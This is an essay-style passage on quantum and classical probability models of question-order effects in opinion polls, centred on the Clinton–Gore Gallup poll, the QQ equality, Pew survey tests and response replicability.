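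The same method limits what the theorem proves about quantum models, because quantum theory with enough dimensions can reproduce any classical table, including the table of 3,000 people. The poll therefore rules out a two-dimensional quantum model in which a yes to soft drugs always means the same thing, but not all quantum models.

### Models of people and models of interviews

Aerts knew that such larger models exist and gave a reason for not using them. In the 1999 essay he accepts that hidden measurements are hidden variables "in a certain sense", but says they belong to the measuring apparatus, not to the thing measured. Physicists want to describe the world independently of their experiments. He argues that because they do not control the extra variables in the apparatus, they leave these variables out of their model of reality, and the resulting probabilities cannot be eliminated.

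In a poll, the elements of the larger model are therefore interviews, not just respondents. Each interview consists of a person, a series of questions and whatever else affected the answers. Unlike "smoker", "yes to soft drugs" no longer picks out a fixed group of people. The table of 3,000 is a valid classical model, but a pollster cannot use it to find out how many people support legalisation.

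This reply is fair, but it supports only the narrower claim that no classical model of the respondents alone can reproduce created answers, not the claim that such answers break the rules of probability. Aerts's reason for leaving out the extra variables also applies better to some of them than to others. Nobody controls where a band breaks or which thought happens to cross a respondent's mind, but the pollster decides the order of the questions, which is the only extra variable needed to reproduce the table of 3,000.

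*Kolmogorovian Censorship, Predictive Incompleteness, and the locality loophole in Bell experiments* (2024) treats disputes about whether quantum probabilities are classical as partly a matter of definitions. That seems right for the word "classical", but the two kinds of model still differ in substance. The larger one can fit any percentages, so its success gives no information about the respondents, whereas the smaller one can fail. If a real poll produced the numbers in the table of 3,000, it would show that people do not simply keep a fixed yes or no answer to each question from one interview to the next.

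Even that would not show that the interview created their answers. Svozil's job applicants, for example, had a definite type throughout but reacted to whichever test came first. Aerts and colleagues similarly conceded in 2003 that a quantum-like pattern of probabilities is not sufficient evidence that something new has emerged, because uncertainty about the context could produce the same pattern.

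## The Clinton and Gore poll

Aerts's three-question poll was imaginary, but Gallup has run real experiments on question order. On 6 and 7 September 1997, its interviewers asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought that Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of his vice-president, Al Gore. Half of the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and the rest heard the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the percentages who said yes.

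| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50 | 57 |
| Gore | 68 | 60 |

Gore's lead was 18 points when each man's question came first, but only 3 points when each came second. In a 2002 review of Gallup's experiments, David Moore called this a consistency effect and explained it by the similarity people saw between the two men. He also described three other patterns, for which Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, give the figures:

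- Contrast: in 1995, the share of people who thought the Republican politician Newt Gingrich honest fell from 41 to 33 per cent when his question came second, while the share for his colleague Bob Dole rose from 60 to 64.
- Addition: in 1996, the share who said that many or almost all white people dislike black people rose from 41 to 53 per cent when that question came second, and the share who said the reverse about black people rose from 46 to 56.
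- Subtraction: in 1999, support for admitting the baseball player Pete Rose to the sport's Hall of Fame fell from 64 to 52 per cent when his question came second, and support for admitting Shoeless Joe Jackson fell from 45 to 33.

### Why fixed answers cannot produce the effect

Suppose everyone had a fixed answer to both questions and simply reported it. Each person would belong to one of four groups, from yes-yes to no-no, whatever the order of the questions. In classical terms, "yes to Clinton and yes to Gore" is the overlap of two sets, which is the same whichever set comes first. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* uses this argument to show that fixed answers on a single sample space rule out an order effect. If the answers were fixed, the two halves of the sample should have given the same results, apart from chance differences.

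The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. If question order made no difference, a gap as large as Clinton's would appear in about 3 per cent of polls of this size, and one as large as Gore's in about 1 per cent. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* also concludes that chance cannot account for the differences in Moore's four polls.

Yukalov and Sornette (2013), in *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*, warn against reading too much into the percentages. On 3 October 1997, Gallup found that 56 per cent thought Clinton honest and 47 per cent thought Gore honest, but by 30 October the figures were 62 and 53. This shift over time does not explain the September result, because both halves of the September sample answered on the same two days.

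The combined answers show more than the totals. Wang and Busemeyer give them for the 879 people who answered yes or no, leaving out the "don't knows", so the totals are somewhat higher than Gallup's. The figures are percentages.

| | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 56.3 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7 | 19.9 |
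| No to both | 28.9 | 21.3 |

When Gore came first, "yes to both" gained 7.3 percentage points and "no to Clinton, yes to Gore" gained 2.2. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 9.5 people in every 100 would therefore have given a different pair of answers in the other order. The rest may or may not have had fixed answers.

The poll is also a real counterpart to the imaginary survey in which a question about smoking raised support for nuclear energy. Of those who heard about Clinton first, 53.5 per cent said yes to him. In the other half, the law of total probability gives the average of Clinton's ratings among people who had just said yes to Gore and people who had just said no:

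0.762 × 0.739 + 0.238 × 0.107 = 0.588

The two figures conflict only if "yes to Clinton" is the same event in both halves of the poll, and a defender of the classical rules will again deny that it is.

### Answers as directions

The communication researcher Zheng Wang and the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer explain such results with the projective model, the standard quantum model of measurement. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and the answers to a question as lines through the arrow's starting point. The lines for yes and no are perpendicular because the answers exclude each other.

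A perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to the line for an answer marks off a length on that line, called the projection. The square of this length is the probability of the answer. The probabilities of yes and no add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem. Once the person has answered, the arrow lies along the line for that answer, with its length restored to 1. The next question starts from this position.

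Suppose that the arrow points at 0 degrees, the line for yes to question A lies at 45 degrees, and the line for yes to question B lies at 20 degrees. The lines for no are then at 135 and 110 degrees. The length of each projection is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line, so if each question comes first,

P(A) = cos² 45° = 0.50

P(B) = cos² 20° = 0.88

Now let B come first. With probability 0.883 the person says yes and the arrow moves to 20 degrees, which is 25 degrees from yes to A. With probability 0.117 the person says no and the arrow moves to 110 degrees, which is 65 degrees from yes to A. Since cos² 25° is 0.821 and cos² 65° is 0.179,

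P(A, asked second) = 0.883 × 0.821 + 0.117 × 0.179 = 0.75

If A comes first, yes and no are equally likely, and the same two angles separate the arrow from yes to B:

P(B, asked second) = 0.5 × 0.821 + 0.5 × 0.179 = 0.50

As with Clinton and Gore, the less popular option gains from coming second and the more popular one loses. The example exaggerates the effect, because A overtakes B. Wang and Busemeyer's own illustration closes the gap, from 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore to 0.50 for both, but it wrongly lowers Clinton's rating instead of raising it.

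The second answer differs from the first with probability 0.179, whatever the first answer was. The probability of answering the two questions differently is therefore about 0.18 in both orders, even though the order changes the probability of answering yes to each.

Aerts's particle on a sphere has the same probabilities when the band can break anywhere, but every angle on the sphere is twice as large. A yes at 45 degrees from the arrow corresponds to a band whose end is 90 degrees from the particle. Unknown breaking points could therefore determine each answer, as in Aerts's machine.

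### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer prove that the probability of different answers is the same in both orders in every projective model, and call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question":

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The proof also holds in more than two dimensions, where an answer can correspond to a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace instead of a line, and the arrow projects onto that subspace. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) give a short derivation in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*

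Let ψ be the arrow, P the projection onto "yes to A", and Q the projection onto "yes to B". The identity operator I leaves the arrow unchanged, so I − P is the projection onto "no to A" and I − Q is the projection onto "no to B". Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P and QQ = Q.

QPψ is what remains of the arrow after a yes to A and then a yes to B, if nobody restores its length in between. Its squared length is the probability of that pair of answers. The squared length of any vector is its inner product with itself, and a projection can move from one side of an inner product to the other, so this probability equals the inner product of ψ with PQPψ. The probability of two no answers follows in the same way. The probability of matching answers is then the inner product of ψ with Mψ, where

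M = PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P)

The second term multiplies out to I − P − Q + PQ + QP − PQP. The two PQP terms cancel, which leaves

M = I − P − Q + PQ + QP

Exchanging P and Q does not change M. Matching answers are therefore equally likely in both orders, and so are different ones.

The result contains no adjustable number, since it holds for any starting arrow, any two projections and any number of dimensions. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that it also holds for a mixture of different people if each of them satisfies the equality and the mixture is the same in both question orders, as it is when the sample is split at random into halves. The derivation requires that answering the first question is the only thing that changes a person's state before the second.

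The equality allows question order to move people from no-no to yes-yes, as in the Clinton and Gore poll. It also allows order to move people between the two mixed pairs, as in the poll on racial hostility. When the question about white people came first, 1.7 per cent said that many white people dislike black people but not the reverse, and 16.1 per cent said only the reverse. When it came second, the figures were 13.8 and 6.0 per cent. The equality forbids a net movement from matching to different answers.

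Wang and Busemeyer also derive a formula for the size of an order effect. Let s be the cosine of the angle between the arrow after a yes to A and the arrow after a yes to B, each asked first. (In spaces with complex numbers, s is the real part of an inner product.) Then

change in A = 2 × p(B yes, then A yes) − 2 × s × √(P(A) × P(B))

Wang and Busemeyer interpret s as the similarity between the two questions. In the two-dimensional example, s is cos 25°, or 0.906, and the formula gives a rise of 0.246, from 0.50 to about 0.75. For Clinton and Gore, s is 0.840 when calculated from the change in Clinton's rating and 0.842 when calculated from the change in Gore's.

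That agreement is the QQ equality in another form, so it adds no evidence. Because s comes from the answers it is meant to explain, the formula can describe all four of Moore's patterns but does not predict which one a new pair of questions will show. Wang and Busemeyer suggest a harder test with three questions, A, B and C. In two dimensions, the similarities of A to B and of B to C should determine that of A to C.

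### Seventy national surveys

In the Clinton and Gore poll, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The shares are within about a third of a percentage point partly by luck, since samples of this size would typically differ by about two percentage points even if the underlying shares were exactly equal.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) reported a stronger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They examined 70 national US surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. The Pew Research Center had conducted 66 of the surveys between 2001 and 2011. These were all the available Pew surveys from that decade that asked two questions in both orders, so the researchers had not selected them for their results.

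Costello and Watts reproduce the main statistics in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. If order had no effect in any of the 66 Pew surveys, the probability of order effects as strong as those observed would be 0.0004. If the QQ equality held in all of them, the probability of departures from it at least as large as those observed would be 0.46. The surveys showed order effects but no significant departure from the equality. Dzhafarov and colleagues reached a similar result when they tested all 72 data sets together.

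The equality also implies that when one kind of mixed answer becomes more common, the other becomes less common by the same amount. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, plot these changes against each other for the 70 surveys. The points lie close to the predicted line, with a correlation of −0.82.

Much of this evidence is weaker than the number of surveys suggests, because a survey with almost no order effect cannot depart far from the equality. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 17 studies with the largest order effects. They measured each effect by adding the two larger offsetting changes and included studies above 0.10. The Clinton and Gore poll has a value of 0.15. Departures from the equality stayed small in these 17 studies too, which is better evidence than the overall test.

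Many of the surveys also covered the same subjects. In 26 of the Pew surveys, the questions were whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the state of the country. In another 15, they were about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The laboratory experiments were small, and one had only 224 participants, too few for the difference of 7.6 percentage points between the two orders to be statistically significant.

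Costello and Watts report that a version of the equality also held, on average, when people estimated the chances of candidates in the 2016 American presidential primaries. They add that it does not seem to hold when people answer other questions between the two. This fits the derivation, because anything that happens between the two questions may change the person's state.

### Rose and Jackson

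The poll about Pete Rose and Joe Jackson clearly broke the rule. The table shows the percentages among people who answered yes or no to admitting the two players to the Hall of Fame.

| | Rose asked first | Jackson asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 33.8 | 41.6 |
| Yes to Rose, no to Jackson | 32.4 | 12.3 |
| No to Rose, yes to Jackson | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| No to both | 32.0 | 39.4 |

About 34 per cent gave different answers to the two questions when Rose came first, compared with 19 per cent when Jackson did. Dzhafarov and colleagues calculate that, if the equality held, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in ten million polls.

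Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model does not apply to this poll. Many respondents knew little about the players, so before each question the interviewer explained why that player was ineligible. Rose faced charges of gambling on baseball games, and Jackson faced charges of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Respondents therefore heard new information between their first answer and the second question, but the derivation assumes that they hear none. *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys*, published by Innovations Report, quotes Wang giving the same explanation.

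The excuse is legitimate because it follows from the model's stated assumption. But Wang and Busemeyer also say that their model predicts the failure, when it only allows for a failure and does not predict its size or direction. Their explanation also came eleven years after Moore published the result.

The excuse also depends on treating the background information as separate from the question. If the charges against Jackson are part of the question about Jackson, then the poll has two questions with nothing in between, and the equality should hold. In both orders, people heard about a player's own case before judging him. The excuse therefore works only if the details of one player's case affect opinions of the other, beyond any effect of answering the question about him. This is plausible, since gambling may look less serious next to fixing the World Series. A poll could test it by reading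 out both cases before asking either question. If Wang and Busemeyer are right, the equality should then hold.

Kang notes that a violation of the equality rejects only the standard projective model, because quantum models with less sharply defined measurements can violate it. That is mathematically correct, but a supporter who counts every success of the equality as evidence for quantum models in general cannot consistently count every failure as evidence against only the projective model.

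### The grand reciprocity equations

The simplest projective models, like the example with angles of 45 and 20 degrees, represent every answer by a single line. They make a stricter prediction, which Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) derive and test in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*.

Let δ be the angle between the lines for yes to A and yes to B. After a yes to A, the arrow lies on the line for that answer, wherever it was before. The probability of a yes to B is then cos² δ. It is the same in the other direction, from B to A, and the lines for no are also separated by δ. So

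p(B yes after A yes) = p(A yes after B yes) = p(B no after A no) = p(A no after B no)

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these and the matching equations for different answers the grand reciprocity equations. In the two-dimensional example, all four probabilities are 0.82. In the Clinton and Gore poll they are far apart:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore | 0.92 |
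| Yes to Gore | Yes to Clinton | 0.74 |
| No to Clinton | No to Gore | 0.62 |
| No to Gore | No to Clinton | 0.89 |

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared each pair of these probabilities in the same 70 surveys and in two laboratory studies. They rejected the simplest quantum model's equations for an experiment when at least one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The equations failed in 65 of the 72 experiments. The other seven showed no order effect, so a classical model with fixed answers could explain them equally well.

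This is to be expected. If the two questions have different lines in a two-dimensional model, nobody can be certain of both answers, because an arrow on the line for yes to Clinton is at an angle to the lines for Gore. Yet some Americans in 1997 surely distrusted both men and would have said so whichever question came first. Aerts's three-question poll has the same difficulty, since a lifelong campaigner for nuclear power became unsettled there after answering a question about capitalism.

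The result does not rule out all models of this kind, because the equations need not hold for a group if the angle between the questions varies from person to person. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues claim that they do, since the equations hold for each person and therefore on average. This would be true if everyone counted equally in the average, but the people who say yes to Clinton in a poll are not a random sample, so each person's weight depends on how likely they were to say yes.

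For example, suppose the Clinton question comes first. Half the respondents see no difference between the two men and are certain to say yes to both. The other half are certain to say no to Clinton, and for them the angle between the questions is 45 degrees. Everyone who says yes to Clinton then also says yes to Gore, but only half of those who say no to Clinton also say no to Gore. The group's answers violate the equations even though each person fits the simplest model. The test therefore rejects a single angle shared by everyone, but not two-dimensional models in which the angle varies from person to person.

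Models with more dimensions also remain viable. They can represent a yes answer by a plane or a larger subspace, so two people who both say yes need not end up in the same state, and one person can be certain of both answers. Wang and Busemeyer had always presented the two-dimensional case as an illustration of a more general model. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this, but ask that anyone who adds dimensions justify them and work out what else they predict. Otherwise the extra dimensions may just let the model fit any poll results.

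### Does the equality need quantum theory?

Yukalov and Sornette object that ordinary classical probabilities satisfy the QQ equality too. In a classical model with fixed answers, "yes to Clinton and no to Gore" has the same probability in both orders, so the equality holds automatically. This is true, but such a model has no order effects, so it does not explain why the share of respondents who answer the two questions differently stays the same in both orders while the ratings of Clinton and Gore change. Yukalov and Sornette themselves say that the asymmetry between the orders is the distinctive feature of the polls. They would want someone to calculate the quantum probabilities independently and show that they match the observed frequencies, which is a much more demanding test than checking one sum.

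Moreira and Wichert raise a different doubt. They compare the quantum projection model with a classical model that also uses projections, and find that both give the same results. They argue that the calculation does not use the interference characteristic of quantum theory. The two-dimensional example partly supports them, since it needs only school trigonometry. The model would make the same predictions if it were called geometric instead of quantum.

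Aerts's machine provides a clearer counterexample. In the earlier case, two bands always break at the centre, one running north–south and the other with one end at A. If the north–south measurement comes first, the particle goes north and then to the end opposite A. If the other measurement comes first, the particle goes to A and then south.

If north and A count as yes, each question gets a yes when asked first and a no when asked second, which is the largest possible order effect. The two answers always differ in both orders, so the QQ equality holds exactly. A system can therefore satisfy the equality without chance or quantum probabilities. Kang proves more generally that the equality holds whenever the second answer differs from the first with the same fixed probability, regardless of which question came first and how it was answered.

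### Answers formed by questioning

Wang and Busemeyer believe that people construct attitudes when they need them, rather than storing them ready-made in memory. Wang told Inside Science that people form their opinions on complex issues according to the immediate situation. On this account, order effects should be strongest for new or unusual pairs of questions, because people with enough experience of a pair can answer both from a single point of view. Clinton and Gore are an awkward example because they had been in office together for more than four years. Wang and Busemeyer could reply that few people had ever judged the two men's honesty one after the other.

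Beyond the order effect itself, the QQ equality shows that the first question's influence follows a pattern. This counts in favour of the projective model over a classical model that merely has a separate table for each order, because the classical model would fit the polls equally well if the equality failed. Wang and Busemeyer's prediction held in the Pew surveys, which could have contradicted it.

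The equality does not settle the dispositional objection, because each respondent may already have had one pair of answers ready for each order of the questions. In that case, the equality would describe how common the different combinations of answers are.

A pollster also cannot use the equality to estimate how many respondents had settled opinions before the interview. People with fixed answers to both questions give the same pair of answers in either order, so the equality still holds however many of them are added to both halves of the sample. It would hold whether 10 per cent of respondents or all of them formed their opinions during the interview.

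## Classical explanations of the same poll

Some classical models do more than keep a separate table for each question order, and give a reason why the QQ equality should hold. Suppose that nobody in the Clinton and Gore poll has an opinion beforehand. People say yes to Clinton with probability 0.50 if his question comes first, and yes to Gore with probability 0.68 if his does. At the second question, a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, perhaps from haste or a wish to seem consistent. Otherwise the respondent answers as if the second question had come first. The ratings in second place are then weighted averages:

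P(Gore, asked second) = r × 0.50 + (1 − r) × 0.68

P(Clinton, asked second) = r × 0.68 + (1 − r) × 0.50

With r at 0.44, Gore falls to 60 per cent, as in the poll, and Clinton rises to 58 per cent, one point higher than in the poll. In this model, no answer exists until the interviewer asks for it, and the first answer helps produce the second. The probabilities are therefore non-epistemic, but they are still entirely classical, because the sample space contains every combination of question order, first answer, repeating or not repeating, and second answer.

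The model predicts pairs of answers less well. People who repeat themselves never give different answers to the two questions, and the others do so half the time, since 0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.50. The predicted share of different answers is therefore 0.56 × 0.50, or 0.28, compared with 0.22 in the poll. The poll's figure excludes "don't knows", but excluding them from the prediction as well only lowers it to 0.27. A larger r would reduce the share, but r would have to exceed 0.5 to match the poll, and the model would then predict a higher figure for Clinton than for Gore when each was asked about second, contrary to the poll.

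### Repetition and the QQ equality

Kang proves that this repetition model satisfies the QQ equality exactly. Let a and b be the probabilities of a yes to each question when it comes first. Only people who do not repeat themselves can give different answers, so in either order

P(different answers) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged. The equality therefore holds for every r, although the ratings themselves depend on the order.

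The proof works only if people are as likely to repeat a yes as a no, or at least if the effects of any difference balance out between the two orders. If people repeated a yes with probability 0.6 but a no with probability only 0.3, about 30 per cent would give different answers to the two questions when Clinton came first and 25 per cent when Gore did.

Repetition also explains why people switched answers far less often after saying yes to Clinton (8 per cent) than after saying no (38 per cent). The simplest quantum models cannot explain this difference. The repetition model predicts switching rates of 13 and 43 per cent, because people who do not repeat their first answer usually say yes to Gore.

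Wang and colleagues considered such a model in 2014 and rejected it. As Kang recounts, the model predicts order effects proportional to the difference between the two first-place ratings, but the correlation in the human data was only 0.04. Repetition can only pull two ratings together, but in Moore's other polls Gingrich's and Dole's ratings moved apart, and both percentages rose in the poll on racial hostility. Repetition may therefore explain the Clinton and Gore poll, but not order effects in general.

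A small change removes most of the error for that one poll. People who trusted Clinton probably tended to trust Gore too, which the first version leaves out. Suppose everyone arrives with an opinion of both men. Out of 100 people, 48 trust both, 5 trust only Clinton, 28 trust only Gore and 19 trust neither. At the second question, a random third of each group repeat their first answer whatever they think, and the rest report their opinion. The table compares the resulting percentages with the poll.

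| | Clinton first: model | Clinton first: poll | Gore first: model | Gore first: poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.7 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 18.7 | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| No to both | 28.3 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 21.3 |

Every figure is within about 1.2 points of the poll, well inside sampling error. I chose the four groups and the third to fit, so this version describes the poll rather than predicting it. Both versions produce an order effect and satisfy the equality, even though everybody in this one had an opinion of both men before the interview and nobody in the first did.

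### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove a much more general result. Suppose that researchers ask people questions in various sequences and record how often each series of answers occurs. A classical model can reproduce all the frequencies as long as later questions do not affect earlier answers, a condition Tull and Ozawa call "no-signalling from the future". The condition could fail if respondents saw the whole questionnaire in advance, because knowing that a question about taxes was coming might change how they answered the first question.

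In the model, a person's state is the list of questions and answers so far, and the probability of the next answer is its frequency in the data among people with the same list. Multiplying these probabilities gives the frequency of the whole series. The condition ensures that the probability of an answer depends only on what came before it, so the model has a single number to use at each step.

A classical model of two yes-no questions asked in both orders needs only three states: a starting state, "yes" and "no". Each question moves the person to "yes" or "no", and the person reports the new state. For the Clinton and Gore poll, the probabilities of moving to "yes" are as follows.

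| State before the question | Asked about Clinton | Asked about Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.535 | 0.762 |
| Yes | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.11 | 0.38 |

If the Clinton question comes first, the probability of two yes answers is 0.535 × 0.92, or 0.49. If the Gore question comes first, it is 0.762 × 0.74, or 0.56. These probabilities and those for all the other pairs of answers match the poll. The condition about later questions cannot fail here, because only one question can follow each first question.

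The argument in *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* against classical order effects therefore applies only to classical models in which answering does not change the person's state. Tull and Ozawa call these Bayesian models and note that most work in quantum cognition has compared quantum models only with them. This comparison is uneven because answering changes the state in the quantum model but cannot change it in the Bayesian model.

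The three-state model is not a plausible theory of the respondent, however. It has six adjustable numbers to match the poll's six independent ones, three for each order, so it would have fitted any other result equally well. It also does not record which question the last answer was about. It therefore predicts that if an interviewer asked about Clinton twice in a row, 26 per cent of those who had just said yes would say no the second time. Tull and Ozawa show that a larger classical model can avoid this problem, but the problem is a serious one for the standard quantum model.

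### Asking the same question again

Someone who has just called Clinton honest will presumably say so again if asked again, even after a question about Gore. Andrei Khrennikov, Irina Basieva, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Jerome Busemeyer called this "response replicability" in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014). They did not expect it for every question. A person who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after being asked "Do you want to lose weight?", but would be unlikely to change their answer about whether they like chocolate.

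The projective model handles an immediate repetition perfectly, because the arrow already lies on the line for the answer. The trouble comes from the question in between. In the example with two questions 25 degrees apart, a person who has said yes to A gives B an answer that moves the arrow away from A's line. The probability of a second yes to A is then

0.821 × 0.821 + 0.179 × 0.179 = 0.71

So 29 per cent of people would contradict themselves within a minute or so.

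More dimensions do not solve the problem. In the notation of the proof of the QQ equality, QPψ is what remains of the arrow after a yes to A and then a yes to B. If the person is then certain to say yes to A again, this arrow must already lie in the subspace for that answer, and another projection onto it changes nothing:

PQPψ = QPψ

If this holds for every starting arrow, then PQP = QP. Reversing the order of the factors on both sides gives PQP = PQ, because PQP is the same in reverse. So QP = PQ, and the two questions cannot show an order effect. Khrennikov and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the condition holds only for arrows close to the person's actual state.

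They also tried measurements that are less sharply defined than projections. These allow people to change their answer when a question is immediately repeated, which suits some experiments in perception, where observers judge a barely visible signal differently from one trial to the next. But if an immediate repetition must always give the same answer, these measurements are ordinary projections. Busemeyer, who developed the projective model of order effects with Wang, was one of the four authors.

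### Putting the order effect into the change of state

*Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) avoids this result by using quantum instruments. A quantum instrument specifies both the probability of each answer and the state that follows it. In the projective model, the first determines the second. The paper lets the two vary separately, so two questions can be compatible in their probabilities (PQ = QP) even though answering one changes the state that determines the answer to the other.

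In their example, each person carries two stored answers, one to A and one to B. Answering either question leaves its stored answer unchanged and sets the other stored answer to the opposite. A person who says yes to A will therefore say no to B and then yes to A again, however often the interviewer alternates between the questions. The order still matters, because the first answer determines both. If everyone starts with two stored yeses, they answer yes to A and no to B when A is asked first, and no to A and yes to B when B is asked first.

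This proves that order effects and replicability are compatible, but it would be a poor model of the Gallup poll, where most people gave the same answer about both men. Ozawa and Khrennikov later added two types of person: one whose stored answers never change, and one who copies each answer to the other question. Tull and Ozawa report that this version fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent. They also point out that it is equivalent to a deterministic classical model, although the original paper wrote it in quantum terms. A person's type and stored answers determine every reply in either order, so the only uncertainty is which type of person, with which stored answers, the pollster has reached.

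The earlier example with 48, 5, 28 and 19 people is a special case of this model, in which a third of people copy their answers and nobody reverses them. Wang and Busemeyer had explained order effects by treating the questions as incompatible in the quantum sense. To allow for people repeating their answers, Ozawa and Khrennikov instead made the questions compatible and attributed the whole effect to a change of state, which a classical model can describe just as well.

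In *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015) kept the sphere and the elastic bands but let an answer change how a band can break, so that a repeated question gets the same answer either always or only usually. They consider partial replicability realistic because people sometimes change a newly formed opinion. They also dropped the assumption that bands break evenly on average, and concluded that the poll fits neither the classical nor the quantum model. But a sphere represents only the two-dimensional quantum model, which Boyer-Kassem and colleagues had already found inadequate.

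### Do people repeat their answers?

Khrennikov and colleagues were almost certain that people repeat their answers, but said they knew of no systematic study of this. Busemeyer and Wang ran one and reported it in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They recruited 325 Americans online and used 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier surveys, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Participants rated the first issue on a scale from 0 to 100, then the second, then the first again. They also had to memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two questions, to make their earlier rating harder to remember.

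Many ratings changed. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's changes over the 12 pairs. This standard deviation averaged about 10 points, and was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. The first issue's rating also tended to move closer to the second's. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the two ratings correlated more strongly after participants had rated the second issue than before.

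These results do not show that people would contradict themselves in a yes-no poll. Someone who moves a slider from 71 to 64 would still say yes. Busemeyer and Wang's quantum model predicts that at most about 10 per cent of people would cross the midpoint. The instructions also invited a change by reminding participants of the issue they had just considered and asking what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT".

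More seriously, nobody rated the same issue twice in a row. Busemeyer and Wang left out this condition because the shorter interval would have made it easier for people to recall their rating. Yet the theories differ most clearly in this condition. The projective model predicts an identical rating, while a classical model with ordinary measurement error predicts a slightly different one. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the change came from the question in between and how much from careless use of the slider.

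Busemeyer and Wang rely more on a pattern across the 12 pairs. Their model predicts that the less two issues correlate, the less the two ratings of the first issue correlate with each other. Across the pairs, the correlation between these two correlations was 0.86, as predicted. But random error could produce much the same pattern. If people rate some issues less precisely than others, the imprecision will weaken both the correlation between such an issue and the other issue in its pair and the correlation between its own two ratings.

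In his 2023 review, *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling*, Khrennikov described this as the only experimental test so far and noted that several researchers had questioned its design. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) still assumes that people typically repeat their answer with probability one. This is probably close to the truth for yes-no questions, but there is very little evidence either way.

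### Fitting a poll and predicting one

A model that can fit any data predicts nothing, which gives supporters of the quantum model a good reply to Tull and Ozawa's theorem. Wang and Busemeyer describe their test of the equality as "*a priori* and parameter free" in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) likewise says there is "no free parameter to absorb a fit failure".

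The equality has no free parameters, but the quantum model does. Its starting arrow and the subspaces for each answer have to come from the data, and with enough dimensions this leaves plenty to adjust. The equality places one condition on the poll's six independent numbers. The simplest quantum model makes further predictions, but they failed in 65 of 72 experiments. The repetition model has only three adjustable numbers, a, b and r, so it also makes testable predictions, and these failed in the surveys.

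The closest classical rival is Ozawa and Khrennikov's deterministic model, which satisfies the equality whatever the mix of people. If each person has one pair of answers ready for each order, there are four possible pairs in each order and so 16 kinds of person. The model allows only the eight kinds whose two answers match in both orders or differ in both. It excludes, for example, someone who trusts both men when Clinton comes first but only Gore when Gore comes first. The equality follows from this restriction, so the model cannot fit a poll that clearly violates it.

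The deterministic model rules out the other eight kinds by assumption. But Clinton was president and Gore his vice president, so an opinion of Clinton might well carry over to Gore and not the other way round. In the projective model, by contrast, the symmetry follows from the way answers change the state. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classical model in which the first answer anchors the second, because that model satisfies the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder have also proposed classical accounts of these order effects, and any such account has to explain the symmetry as well as allow it.

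Timing also favours the quantum side, since Ozawa and Khrennikov built their model when the equality was already well known. Their model, however, allows people to repeat their answers when asked the same question again, which the projective model cannot do without losing the order effect. Supporters of the projective model can reply that people remember what they said, but *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* anticipates this reply, arguing that if ordinary memory explains why people repeat an answer, ordinary psychology might also explain why the first question affects the second, and there would be less need for quantum theory.

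Kang also tested the equality on a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 18 pairs of questions asked in both orders. Five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it, but the answers to 17 of the pairs were nearly deterministic, with one option usually having a probability above 0.99. Swapping the labels on the options changed whether four pairs satisfied the equality. The results therefore do not show what mechanism produced the answers.

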